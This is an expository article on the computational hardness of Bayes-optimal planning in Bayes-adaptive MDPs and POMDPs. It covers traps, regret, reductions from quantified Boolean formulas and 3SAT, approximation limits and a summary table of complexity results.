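# Computational hardness of Bayesian planning when some mistakes cannot be undone

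## What is Bayes-optimal planning, and what makes a mistake permanent?

Bayes-optimal planning is the problem of choosing actions when an agent does not know how its environment works but can assign probabilities to the possibilities. The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate environment and looks for the rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected reward, taking into account that early actions reveal facts that later actions can use. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. The best rule settles how to balance exploring against using what the agent already knows, because it explores only when the expected gain in later reward justifies the reward given up. Finding this rule can require an enormous amount of computation.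 Some environments add a second difficulty because they allow mistakes that no later action can repair.

### States, actions and beliefs

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. At each step, the agent sees the current state, takes an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has seen so far. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that a reward of 1 at every step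 gives a value of 1.

When the agent knows all the probabilities, planning is easy. The best value from each state satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big((1-\gamma)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big),$$

and standard methods solve it quickly even for large numbers of states.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, takes away the clear view of the state. At each step the agent gets an observation that may not reveal where it is. A robot whose camera shows a corridor, in a building with four identical corridors, is in this position. The best it can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states it might be in, and revise it by Bayes' rule. If state $s'$ produces observation $o$ with probability $O(o\mid s')$, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief is

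$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The agent computes how likely each state was before the observation, multiplies that by the probability of the observation in that state, and rescales the results so they sum to one.

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP the agent sees the state perfectly well. What it lacks is the transition table. There are $N$ hypotheses, each a fully specified MDP on the same states and actions, with tables $T_1,\dots,T_N$. A single random draw from the prior picks one of them before the first step, and it stays in force for good. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ is evidence, and the belief over hypotheses changes accordingly:

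$$b'(i)=\frac{b(i)\,T_i(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_j b(j)\,T_j(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

(Older work usually puts a continuous prior on the transition probabilities. A finite list is simpler, and it is enough to bring out the difficulties.)

Bordais and Raskin (2026) illustrate the update with a small card game in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, a finite list of MDPs is called a multi-environment MDP. With a prior over the list, it is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the game, a deck holds three cards, two of one type and one of the other, and the player does not know whether type 1 or type 2 has the extra copy. The player may draw a card, look at it and put it back. Suppose the prior is 1/4 for "more 1s" and 3/4 for "more 2s", and the first card is a 2. That card has probability 1/3 under the first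 hypothesis and 2/3 under the second, so the weights become 1/12 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/7 and 6/7. If the card had been a 1, the belief would have moved to 2/5 and 3/5.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes. Its full state is the pair $(s,i)$, where $s$ is the visible state and $i$ is the true hypothesis. The agent observes only $s$, and every transition from $(s,i)$ leads to some $(s',i)$ with the same $i$. Brunskill (2012), in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, used this equivalence to apply existing POMDP software to such problems.

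The fixed hidden part does matter, though. In a general POMDP the hidden state can change, so an agent that knows it can lose track again. Here, an agent that becomes certain of the hypothesis stays certain. The entropy of the agent's belief, which measures its uncertainty, also cannot rise on average, although it can rise on a particular draw. In the card game, entropy starts at 0.81 bits and rises to 0.97 if the player sees the unexpected 1 or falls to 0.59 after a 2, so the expected entropy after the draw is 0.75. This extra structure could make Bayes-adaptive MDPs easier to solve than general POMDPs, so a proof that general POMDPs are hard does not automatically cover them.

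### What the best policy earns, and what ignorance costs

Once the belief counts as part of the state, the Bellman equation applies again. Write $P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_i b(i)T_i(s'\mid s,a)$ for the chance of landing in $s'$ when the agent averages over its hypotheses, and $b'$ for the updated belief. Then

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big((1-\gamma)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big).$$

The solution at the starting state and the prior is the Bayes-optimal value, the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve. A policy that achieves it is Bayes-optimal. The equation accounts for the value of information through $b'$ rather than a separate term, since a sharper belief lets the agent choose better actions later. A Bayes-optimal policy will therefore take a low-reward action now if what it learns increases expected later reward by more than the reward it gives up.

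The equation defines the answer but doesn't give a fast way to compute it. Arumugam and Singh describe the obvious method, which replaces the continuum of beliefs with a finite grid and fills in a table backwards from the last step. The work is proportional to the size of the table, which has one row for each combination of state and grid belief. If probabilities come in steps of one tenth, each state has about 20 million grid beliefs with 20 hypotheses and 8.2 billion with 40. That grid is still too coarse to represent the uniform prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability smaller than one tenth.

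How good is a policy? One natural yardstick is an agent with perfect information. Let $V_i^*$ be the best value in hypothesis $i$ for someone who knows that $i$ is true. The hindsight value averages this over the prior, and the Bayesian regret of a policy $\pi$ is its shortfall from that average:

$$V^{\text{hind}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b(i)\,V_i^*,\qquad \text{Regret}(\pi)=V^{\text{hind}}-V^{\pi}.$$

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the hindsight value is never below the Bayes-optimal value. This is because an agent that learns the true model could ignore it and play the Bayes-optimal policy. The two values are equal when, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true model.

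It helps to split the regret in two:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)=\big(V^{\text{hind}}-V^{\text{Bayes}}\big)+\big(V^{\text{Bayes}}-V^{\pi}\big).$$

The first bracket is the loss from not knowing which hypothesis is true. No policy can reduce this loss, even with unlimited computing power, so the best possible policy can still have high regret. The second bracket is the loss from planning badly, and only this loss is related to computational hardness.

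### Traps

Most mistakes only waste time. An agent that takes a wrong turn and walks back loses a few dozen steps of reward, which hardly matters if it cares about a long enough future. A discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds roughly to a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so theorists make "long enough" precise with the long-horizon limit, in which $\gamma$ tends to 1 while values stay rescaled between 0 and 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, wasting 100 steps lowers the value by at most $1-\gamma^{100}$, which tends to 0 in this limit. The bound is about 0.095 when $\gamma=0.999$ and about 0.001 when $\gamma=0.99999$.

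A trap is a mistake whose cost does not fade in this way: a state, or the action leading to it, after which the best long-run reward is permanently lower. Writing $Q_i^*(s,a)$ for the best value in hypothesis $i$ when the agent starts in $s$ with action $a$, the action is a trap if

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}Q_i^*(s,a)<\lim_{\gamma\to1}V_i^*(s).$$

The subscript $i$ matters because the same action can be a trap under one hypothesis and sensible under another. Brunskill tested planning on the Wumpus world, a grid on which the agent hunts a monster and must avoid pits. The prior covers 3,840 possible layouts, and stepping onto a given square is fatal in some of them and harmless in the rest.

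An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other state. Such an MDP has no traps, because the agent can always return to where it was and continue from there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, treats "irreversible transition" and "trap" as the same thing, but for some purposes it is useful to distinguish them. For example, a one-way door into an equally good room is irreversible, so the MDP is not communicating, but the door is not a trap because the agent loses nothing by going through it.

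The diameter turns this yes-or-no property into a number. For each pair of states, take the policy that travels from the first to the second in the shortest expected time. The diameter is the longest of those times:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big).$$

The diameter is infinite when some state cannot be reached from another. A large finite diameter can be nearly as bad. Suppose the only way out of a ditch is a jump that succeeds one time in a thousand. Escaping takes 1,000 steps on average, so the ditch is effectively a trap for an agent with a horizon of 100 steps. Guarantees for learning without traps therefore tend to weaken as the diameter grows. Kosoy's explanation is that a trap can develop as the diameter goes to infinity.

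### Two sinks

Kosoy illustrates how traps affect regret with an example that has two hypotheses and one decision. In environment 1, action A sends the agent to a sink (a state it can never leave) with reward −1 at every step, and action B sends it to a sink with reward +1 at every step. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The prior gives each environment probability 1/2.

For any policy, let $p$ be the probability that it chooses A. Counting reward from entry into the sink, the policy's value is $1-2p$ in environment 1 and $2p-1$ in environment 2, which averages to zero. An agent that knew which environment it was in would get +1 in either. The Bayesian regret is therefore 1 for every policy and every discount factor. A longer horizon does not help, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after making the one choice that matters. Kosoy uses this to explain why AIXI,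 Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with a prior over all computable environments, satisfies no regret bound over those environments, since they include pairs like this one.

Bayes-optimality still applies in this example. With an even prior, every policy is Bayes-optimal and has value 0. If environment 1 has probability 0.9, the agent should choose B and expect a value of 0.8. The remaining regret of 0.2 is due entirely to not knowing which environment it is in. Kosoy's earlier post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps* (2018), also notes that requiring regret to vanish is a problem when there are traps, while Bayes-optimality remains well defined.

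In the two-sink case, regret persists even though finding the Bayes-optimal action takes only one comparison of two probabilities, so persistent regret does not imply that planning is computationally hard.

### When a permanent choice does little harm

The full card game adds a final guess. The player may draw as often as the rules allow and then has one chance to name the type with more copies. If a right guess leads to a sink with reward 1 at every step and a wrong guess leads to a sink with reward 0, then a wrong guess is a trap in the strict sense.

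With an even prior and no draws the player is right half the time. This is the two-sink case again, apart from the scale of the rewards. After one draw the best guess is the type on the card, which is right with probability 2/3. A second draw adds nothing: the two cards agree on the right answer with probability 4/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9, in which case the player is back to a coin flip, so the total is $4/9+2/9=2/3$. After three draws the player goes with the majority and is right if the deck's common type came up at least twice:

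$$\Big(\tfrac23\Big)^3+3\Big(\tfrac23\Big)^2\Big(\tfrac13\Big)=\tfrac{8}{27}+\tfrac{12}{27}=\tfrac{20}{27}\approx 0.74.$$

With five draws, the chance of winning is 64/81, about 0.79. Bordais and Raskin note that no strategy is certain to win, because a run of misleading cards is always possible, but that enough draws bring the chance of winning arbitrarily close to 1.

A flexible stopping rule is faster than a fixed number of draws. Each card doubles the odds in favour of its own type, so the player only needs to remember how far one type is ahead of the other. A player who keeps drawing until one type leads by seven has odds of 128 to 1 and guesses right 99.2% of the time, after fewer than 21 draws on average. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the delay reduces the value by about 0.2%. The policy has a value of roughly 0.99, compared with a hindsight value of 1. The losses from delay and wrong guesses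 both shrink towards zero as the horizon grows and the player waits for a larger lead.

Suppose the agent must guess after a single draw. The Bayes-optimal value is then 2/3 and the regret 1/3, however long the horizon. A wrong guess does as much harm as before, but the agent can no longer gather enough evidence before guessing. An agent can cope with a permanent choice when it can learn enough beforehand with little loss. The card game is also easy because drawing is obviously the safe experiment. In a larger problem, the agent may have to work out which experiments are safe and in what order to do them, and this is where computation starts to matter.

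### How theorists measure difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. It mostly studies yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem is restated as whether some policy reaches an expected value of at least $c$. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can always answer within a polynomial number of steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, where $n$ is the input length. Computer scientists roughly equate P with the problems that are feasible to solve. For $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

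NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if nobody can find the proof quickly. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026, though most computer scientists believe the two differ, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Hardness results for planning usually take the form "no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP".

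PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory each time. PSPACE is relevant to planning under uncertainty, where a plan has to say what to do after every possible sequence of observations. The number of sequences can be exponential in the number of steps, so writing out the plan may be infeasible even when a computer can evaluate its branches one by one in polynomial memory.

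Reductions are how theorists transfer hardness from one problem to another. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If it exists, a fast algorithm for Y also solves X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete work the same way one level up. To prove a planning problem hard, one therefore starts from a problem already known to be hard and builds environments in which good planning would solve it. (The direction is easy to get backwards.)

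An exact optimum is often unnecessary, so it matters whether approximation is easier. An additive guarantee means that the policy's value is at least $V^{\text{Bayes}}-\varepsilon$. In the card game with one draw allowed, a player who guesses without looking gets 1/2 when 2/3 was possible, an additive loss of 1/6. Bordais and Raskin state the matching yes-or-no question as a "gap problem", where the answer must be yes if the value is at least $\alpha$ and no if it is at most $\alpha-\varepsilon$, and either answer is allowed in between. If the gap problem is hard, so is estimating the value to within a small fraction of $\varepsilon$.

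A multiplicative guarantee means that a policy earns at least a fixed fraction of the Bayes-optimal value. The player who guesses blind has an approximation ratio of $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac23 = \tfrac34$. Ratios make sense only when rewards are never negative; in the two-sink case with an even prior the ratio would be 0/0. For values between 0 and 1, a ratio of $\rho$ implies an additive loss of at most $1-\rho$, but a small additive loss does not imply a good ratio. If the Bayes-optimal value is 0.001, a policy that earns nothing has an additive loss of only 0.001 but a ratio of zero. A proof that good ratios are unattainable can therefore use only problems where even the best policy earns very little, in which case it does not rule out a small additive loss.

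All of these statements depend on what counts as the size of the input. Kosoy's 2018 post calls planning feasible "in the weak sense" when the running time is polynomial in the size of an explicit list of the hypotheses, with every transition table and reward function written out. This means polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. An environment with 20 unknown on-off switches can be described in one line, but it yields 1,048,576 hypotheses, and a weakly feasible planner can spend time on each of them. As Kosoy says, in practice this covers only a small number of small MDPs. Weak feasibility is therefore a modest achievement for an algorithm, but a problem that lacks it is very hard, because no planner can solve it even in time polynomial in the size of the full list.

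## How hard is planning when the state is partly hidden?

When an agent sees the state at every step, it can plan in polynomial time. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is harder when the agent sees less. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a finite number of steps is NP-complete if the agent gets no observations and PSPACE-complete if it gets partial ones. Partial observations make the problem harder than no observations because the agent needs a plan for reacting to each of them, while an agent without observations only has to pick a list of actions.

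In both results, the input is the complete tables of transitions, observations and rewards, and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of those tables. Planning in a general POMDP is therefore not feasible even in the weak sense, unless P = PSPACE.

### From a formula to a planning problem

The hardness proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula has true-or-false variables, each introduced by "there exists" or "for all", and a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. One can read the formula as a game in which one player sets the "there exists" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables, in the order the variables appear. The formula is true if the "there exists" player has a strategy that satisfies every clause whatever the opponent does. Deciding whether a formula is true is the standard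 PSPACE-complete problem.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, outline how the proof turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a POMDP:

1. Before the first action, a random draw picks one of the $m$ clauses. The agent never learns which.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent's action sets each "there exists" variable. A fair coin sets each "for all" variable, and the agent sees how it lands.
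3. The hidden state keeps track of the chosen clause and of whether some value so far has satisfied it.
4. After the last variable, the agent pays a cost of 1 if the chosen clause is still unsatisfied, and nothing otherwise.

The state needs to record only one clause at a time, so the number of states grows like $m$ times the number of variables, and a computer can write down the whole POMDP quickly.

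If the formula is true, the agent can play the winning strategy. Every clause then holds for every run of coin flips, and the expected cost is exactly 0. If the formula is false, every policy fails on at least one run of coin flips. With $r$ coin flips that run has probability $2^{-r}$, and it leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, which is the hidden one with probability at least $1/m$. So

$$\text{expected cost}\ \ge\ \frac{2^{-r}}{m}.$$

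A planner that could tell whether the best cost is exactly 0 would therefore decide whether the formula is true.

Take the clauses $(x\lor y)$ and $(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$, which both hold only when $x$ and $y$ differ. The formula "for all $x$ there exists $y$" is true because the agent can see the coin set $x$, pick the opposite value for $y$, and incur no cost. "There exists $y$ such that for all $x$" is false because no single $y$ differs from both values of $x$. In this case the agent must choose $y$ before the coin sets $x$. Half the time the coin matches $y$ and one of the two clauses fails. The failed clause is the hidden one in half of those cases, so the expected cost is 1/4, which equals the bound above.

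The clause must be hidden because an agent that knew which clause it had to satisfy in the second game could choose $y$ to suit that clause and always avoid the penalty. The false formula would then look true. Without that knowledge, the agent needs a single way of setting the variables that satisfies every clause.

That proves the problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. It is no harder, because a computer can find the best value by recursion with little memory. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, writes the value of a belief with $t$ steps to go in terms of the beliefs that can follow it with $t-1$ steps to go. With two possible observations and 50 steps there are about $10^{15}$ observation sequences, but the computer can go through them one at a time, storing only the current sequence and a running total for each of the 50 levels.

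Doing the slow part of planning in advance, and giving the agent a compact summary that lets it act quickly later, probably does not work either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even with unlimited precomputation, an agent limited to polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy in every POMDP.

### Does allowing some error help?

The bound $2^{-r}/m$ is a weak point in this proof. With 30 coin flips and 100 clauses, the best cost for a false formula may be as small as one part in 107 billion. A planner that always came within a millionth of the best value could not reliably distinguish that formula from a true one, so the proof does not show that such a planner would be slow. It shows hardness only for planners whose additive error is exponentially small. Littman's hardness results for finite horizons have the same limitation, because they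 concern deciding whether some policy keeps the total reward at exactly zero when rewards are never positive.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) closes much of this gap. Its simplest construction gives the agent no observations and starts from the NP-complete problem 3SAT, where all the variables are "there exists" variables. A random draw again picks a hidden clause, and the agent sets the variables one by one. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. No coin flips shrink this bound further, but it is still small when there are many clauses.

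The next step amplifies it. Lusena and colleagues chain together $m^2$ copies of the game, each with a fresh hidden clause. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds in all of them, and a single failure sends it to a sink with no reward. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent repeats a satisfying assignment and earns 1 for certain. If it is not, the chance of getting through is at most

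$$\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

With ten clauses, the best value in the unsatisfiable case is already below 0.00005. Any polynomial-time planner that guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best value, however small, would distinguish the satisfiable case from the unsatisfiable one and prove P = NP. Because the best value in the satisfiable case is 1, relative and additive errors are equivalent here, and guaranteeing a fixed additive error below 1 is just as hard. The result does not depend on problems where even the best policy earns almost nothing.

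Lusena and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents with observations, under a different assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best value of every POMDP with non-negative rewards to within a fixed relative error if and only if P = PSPACE. They state the result for the value because just writing out the policy can take exponential space. The proof has to use coin flips again, which brings back the tiny gap. To widen it, they use Adi Shamir's 1992 work on interactive proofs, which turns any PSPACE question into a game of choices and coin flips that the best strategy wins either almost always or almost never.

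The resulting POMDP repeats this game over many rounds. In each round, the agent and the coins first set all the variables, and then the agent gives the values again as the process goes through the formula. The agent could cheat by changing its answers, so before the round begins, the process stores a hidden value for one random variable. Half the time the variable is then set to a different value, and the round ends early without reward. Otherwise, the agent receives a reward of 2 if its answers satisfy the formula. If it contradicts the stored value when it gives the values again, it goes to a "penalty box" that it can never leave.

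An example shows how the rounds help. Suppose there are ten variables and 200 rounds, and the best honest strategy wins with probability either above 3/4 or below 1/4. The total expected reward is above 150 in the first case and below 70 in the second, even if the agent cheats optimally, because cheating adds at most 20 in total. An estimate that never exceeded the true value and was always at least half of it would distinguish the two cases. Since the agent can collect at most 400, the expected reward is more than 0.375 of the maximum in the first case and less than 0.175 in the second. This also rules out a small constant additive error when reward is measured as a fraction of the maximum.

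Lusena and colleagues give a more general argument about additive error, but it requires rewards with no fixed upper limit. If you multiply all the rewards by 1,000, an additive error of 1 shrinks to 0.001 on the original scale, so an algorithm that guarantees any fixed additive error could be used to guarantee any other. The argument doesn't work when values have to stay between 0 and 1.

The distinction matters for an earlier positive result, which Lusena and colleagues describe. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko (1996) studied agents that try to reach a goal, so the value is the probability of reaching it. They found that if at most $q$ states share any one observation, and $q$ stays fixed as the problem grows, an algorithm can get within a constant additive error of the best value. This result needs no unproved assumption, and it is consistent with the hardness results because in those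 constructions the number of states that share an observation grows with the formula.

Another positive result, from Hsu, Lee and Rong's *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, measures difficulty by the number of small balls needed to cover the beliefs an agent can reach. For discounted rewards, their algorithm estimates the best value to within an additive $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in that number. It searches forward through possible futures and reuses an old value when it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated. Their example is Tag, in which a robot on a 29-cell grid chases a target that it sees only when both are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, yet point-based algorithms, which work from a sample of reachable beliefs, solved it in under a minute. The robot always knows its own position, so its beliefs fall into pieces of about 29 dimensions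 each.

Hsu and colleagues prove that estimating the value to within a fixed relative error remains NP-hard even when an *optimal* policy can reach only a few beliefs. The approximation becomes easy if the planner is given a good set of points covering those beliefs, so the hard part is finding out which beliefs matter.

### When there is no last step

If the number of steps is unlimited, rather than finite as it has been so far, the exact question may have no algorithm. In 1996 Littman listed this as an open problem and suspected that no algorithm exists. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later proved it. Bovy and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even with discounted rewards, so no algorithm, however slow, answers correctly for every POMDP.

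For discounted rewards, the undecidable question is whether the best value reaches an exact threshold $c$. A computer can still approximate the value as closely as needed. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps contributes at most 0.01 to the rescaled value, so to get within that error the computer only needs to solve the problem for those 459 steps. Repeating this with smaller and smaller errors eventually shows whether the value is above or below $c$, unless the two are equal. In that case the procedure never stops, and no other procedure can detect every such tie. Approximation takes more computation as the horizon grows. For $\gamma=0.9999$, the same accuracy requires planning about 46,000 steps ahead.

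Planning is harder without discounting, because a reward that arrives after a million steps counts as much as an early one, so there is no safe point to cut off the search. Even approximating the best infinite-horizon policy that depends on the time and the latest observation is uncomputable, according to Lusena and colleagues, who credit the result to Madani, Hanks and Condon.

One infinite-horizon question does have an algorithm. Littman asks whether some policy is certain never to incur a penalty. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on the exact probabilities. The number of sets of possible states is finite (1,048,575 non-empty sets for 20 states), so an algorithm can treat each set as a state of a new, fully visible problem. The question is EXPTIME-complete, where EXPTIME is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. P is known to be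 smaller than EXPTIME, so this hardness result, unlike the others, does not rest on an unproved assumption.

### Agents without memory

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of histories a plan has to cover. A memoryless policy avoids this by choosing each action from the latest observation alone, or from the observation and the step number. Such a policy can be written as a table, and a computer can calculate its expected reward in polynomial time by updating the probability of each state at every step. Deciding whether some memoryless policy has an expected reward of at least $c$ over a finite horizon is therefore in NP.

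Planning is still NP-complete when the agent has no memory. Lusena and colleagues prove this by turning a 3SAT formula into a walk through its clauses, with one state for each place where a variable appears. The agent sees only the variable's name and must answer "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the walk moves to the next clause. Otherwise, it moves to the next variable in the same clause. The agent earns 1 if it gets through every clause, but if it runs out of variables in a clause, it ends in a sink with no reward. A memoryless agent must give the same answer every time it sees the same variable, so it can get through every clause only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

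This problem would be trivial for an agent with memory. The walk has no randomness, so the agent could count its steps, work out which clause it was in, and answer differently each time. It would always succeed, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Restricting the agent to memoryless policies lowers the worst-case complexity from PSPACE to NP, but it also makes some easy problems hard.

Even finding a policy that does at least as well as the average memoryless policy is hard. In the same construction, only an optimal policy does that well, so finding one in polynomial time would imply P = NP.

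Memoryless policies can also perform badly. In one of Littman's examples, an agent walking home from a store may end up in either of two woods that look the same. Home is to the left of one and to the right of the other, so an agent that always does the same thing in the woods may never get home. If it can randomise, its best memoryless policy is to go right with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59. Littman remarks that an irrational answer to even such a small problem suggests that exact solutions are difficult to compute.

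Planning remains hard when policies can use a small amount of memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) uses a similar 3SAT encoding to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a policy can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. When the only limit on a policy is the length of its description, finding the best one is thought to be harder than any problem in NP. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in a class between NP and PSPACE, because even calculating the expected reward of a given short policy is hard.

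### Which restrictions on the environment lower the complexity?

One can restrict the environment instead of the agent. Bovy and colleagues classify how hard planning is in several such cases with finite horizons, and the size of the best plan explains most of the differences in difficulty.

In a blind MDP every state gives the same observation, so a plan is one sequence of actions. A computer can check a given plan quickly, and the planning problem is NP-complete.

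Planning is also NP-complete in a deterministic POMDP, where the agent has observations and the unknown starting state is the only source of chance. Under a given plan, each starting state leads to one fixed path, and observations can only split the possible starting states into smaller groups. With 100 states there are never more than 100 groups at any step, and Littman uses this to show that a 50-step plan needs at most 5,000 entries.

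Whether an occasional glimpse of the true state makes planning easier depends on what the agent sees between glimpses. In a semi-observable MDP, the agent sees either the exact state or nothing, and the probability of seeing the state may vary from state to state. After each glimpse the agent can follow a fixed sequence of actions until the next one, so its plan needs only the last state it saw, the time when it saw it, and the current time. For 100 states and 50 steps, the plan is a table of at most 250,000 entries. The planning problem is NP-complete.

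A revealing POMDP also shows the true state with positive probability at every step, but it may give partial hints at other times. The agent has to react to these hints, so the number of relevant histories again grows very quickly, and the problem is PSPACE-hard. To prove this, Bovy and colleagues take the hard POMDP described earlier and reveal the state half the time. There is still some chance that the agent never sees the state, so it can achieve zero expected cost only if it also plays perfectly in that case.

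That chance halves with every step, so over 60 steps it is about $10^{-18}$. The proof therefore applies to exact planning and does not show that planning to within a constant error is hard. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) reports that planning takes much less time, only quasipolynomial, under a different condition, in which observations always carry some information about the state. Revelation also makes several infinite-horizon questions about reaching a goal decidable, although they are undecidable for general POMDPs.

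The table lists the main results for a single known model and a known starting belief.

| Model | Horizon | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | P-complete |
| General POMDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP, rewards never negative | Finite | What is the best value, to within a fixed relative error? | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE |
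| General POMDP, memoryless agent | Finite | Is the best memoryless value at least $c$? | NP-complete |
| Blind MDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | NP-complete |
| Blind MDP, rewards never negative | Finite | Which policy is within a fixed relative error of the best? | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| Deterministic POMDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | NP-complete |
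| Semi-observable MDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | NP-complete |
| Revealing POMDP | Finite | Is the best value at least $c$? | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP | Infinite | Can some policy be certain of never paying a cost? | EXPTIME-complete |
| General POMDP | Infinite, discounted | Is the best value at least $c$? | Undecidable |
| General POMDP | Infinite, discounted | What is the best value, to within $\varepsilon$? | Computable |

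### A prior or the worst case?

Bovy and colleagues mainly study a different problem, where the agent has a list of possible POMDPs but no prior over them, and looks for the policy with the highest value in the worst of them. In the two-sink example with probability 0.9 on environment 1, the Bayes-optimal choice is action B, with an expected value of 0.8. An agent preparing for the worst environment instead flips a fair coin, which guarantees only 0, because any other policy has a negative value in one of the two environments.

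A standard theorem about zero-sum games connects the two problems. For finite horizons,

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i^\pi=\min_p\max_\pi\sum_i p_i V_i^\pi,$$

where $p$ ranges over all priors. The best worst-case value equals the Bayes-optimal value under the least favourable prior, which in the example is the even one. The right-hand side minimises a convex function of the prior, a task for which fast methods exist. A fast exact planner that worked for every prior would therefore also solve the worst-case problem quickly. So if the worst-case problem is hard, no such planner exists, though any particular prior may still be easy.

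For blind MDPs and deterministic POMDPs, the worst-case problem remains NP-complete when there is a list of environments instead of one. A random choice among blind MDPs is itself a blind MDP with more states, and the same is true of deterministic POMDPs, so short plans still suffice. The agent needs to randomise over at most as many plans as there are environments.

Other lists are much harder than their members. Bovy and colleagues consider ordinary MDPs with identical dynamics and rewards, where only the labels that the agent sees for the states differ. Each of them is easy alone, but planning for the worst one is PSPACE-hard. The proof gives every clause of a formula its own set of labels and shifts the sets around from one environment to the next, so that a label no longer tells the agent which clause it is facing. This recreates the hidden clause of 1987 in environments that each show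 their state in full. (The next section asks how hard planning is under a prior when the agent can read the state and only the environment is unknown.)

Finding the best memoryless policy is also harder for a list of environments than for one POMDP. In one POMDP with a finite horizon, the best policy based on the latest observation and the step number never needs to randomise. With a list of environments, the best such policy usually does need to randomise, and a memoryless agent cannot coordinate its random choices across steps. Finding the best probabilities then amounts to solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, a problem whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE.

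## How hard is it when only the environment is unknown and wrong moves are permanent?

In the hardness proofs for POMDPs, part of the state is hidden from the agent. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent sees the state and is unsure only about which hypothesis is true, and any hypothesis it rules out stays ruled out. In a 2018 post, Kosoy asked whether these restrictions are enough for a polynomial-time planner to get close to the Bayes-optimal value when there are traps.

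Posterior sampling draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current belief, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates the belief and draws again. According to Kosoy, when there are no traps (mistakes that cannot be undone), it runs in time polynomial in the size of the full list of hypotheses, and its value approaches the Bayes-optimal value in the long-horizon limit. When there are traps, it fails because it eventually draws a hypothesis under which a fatal action looks harmless.

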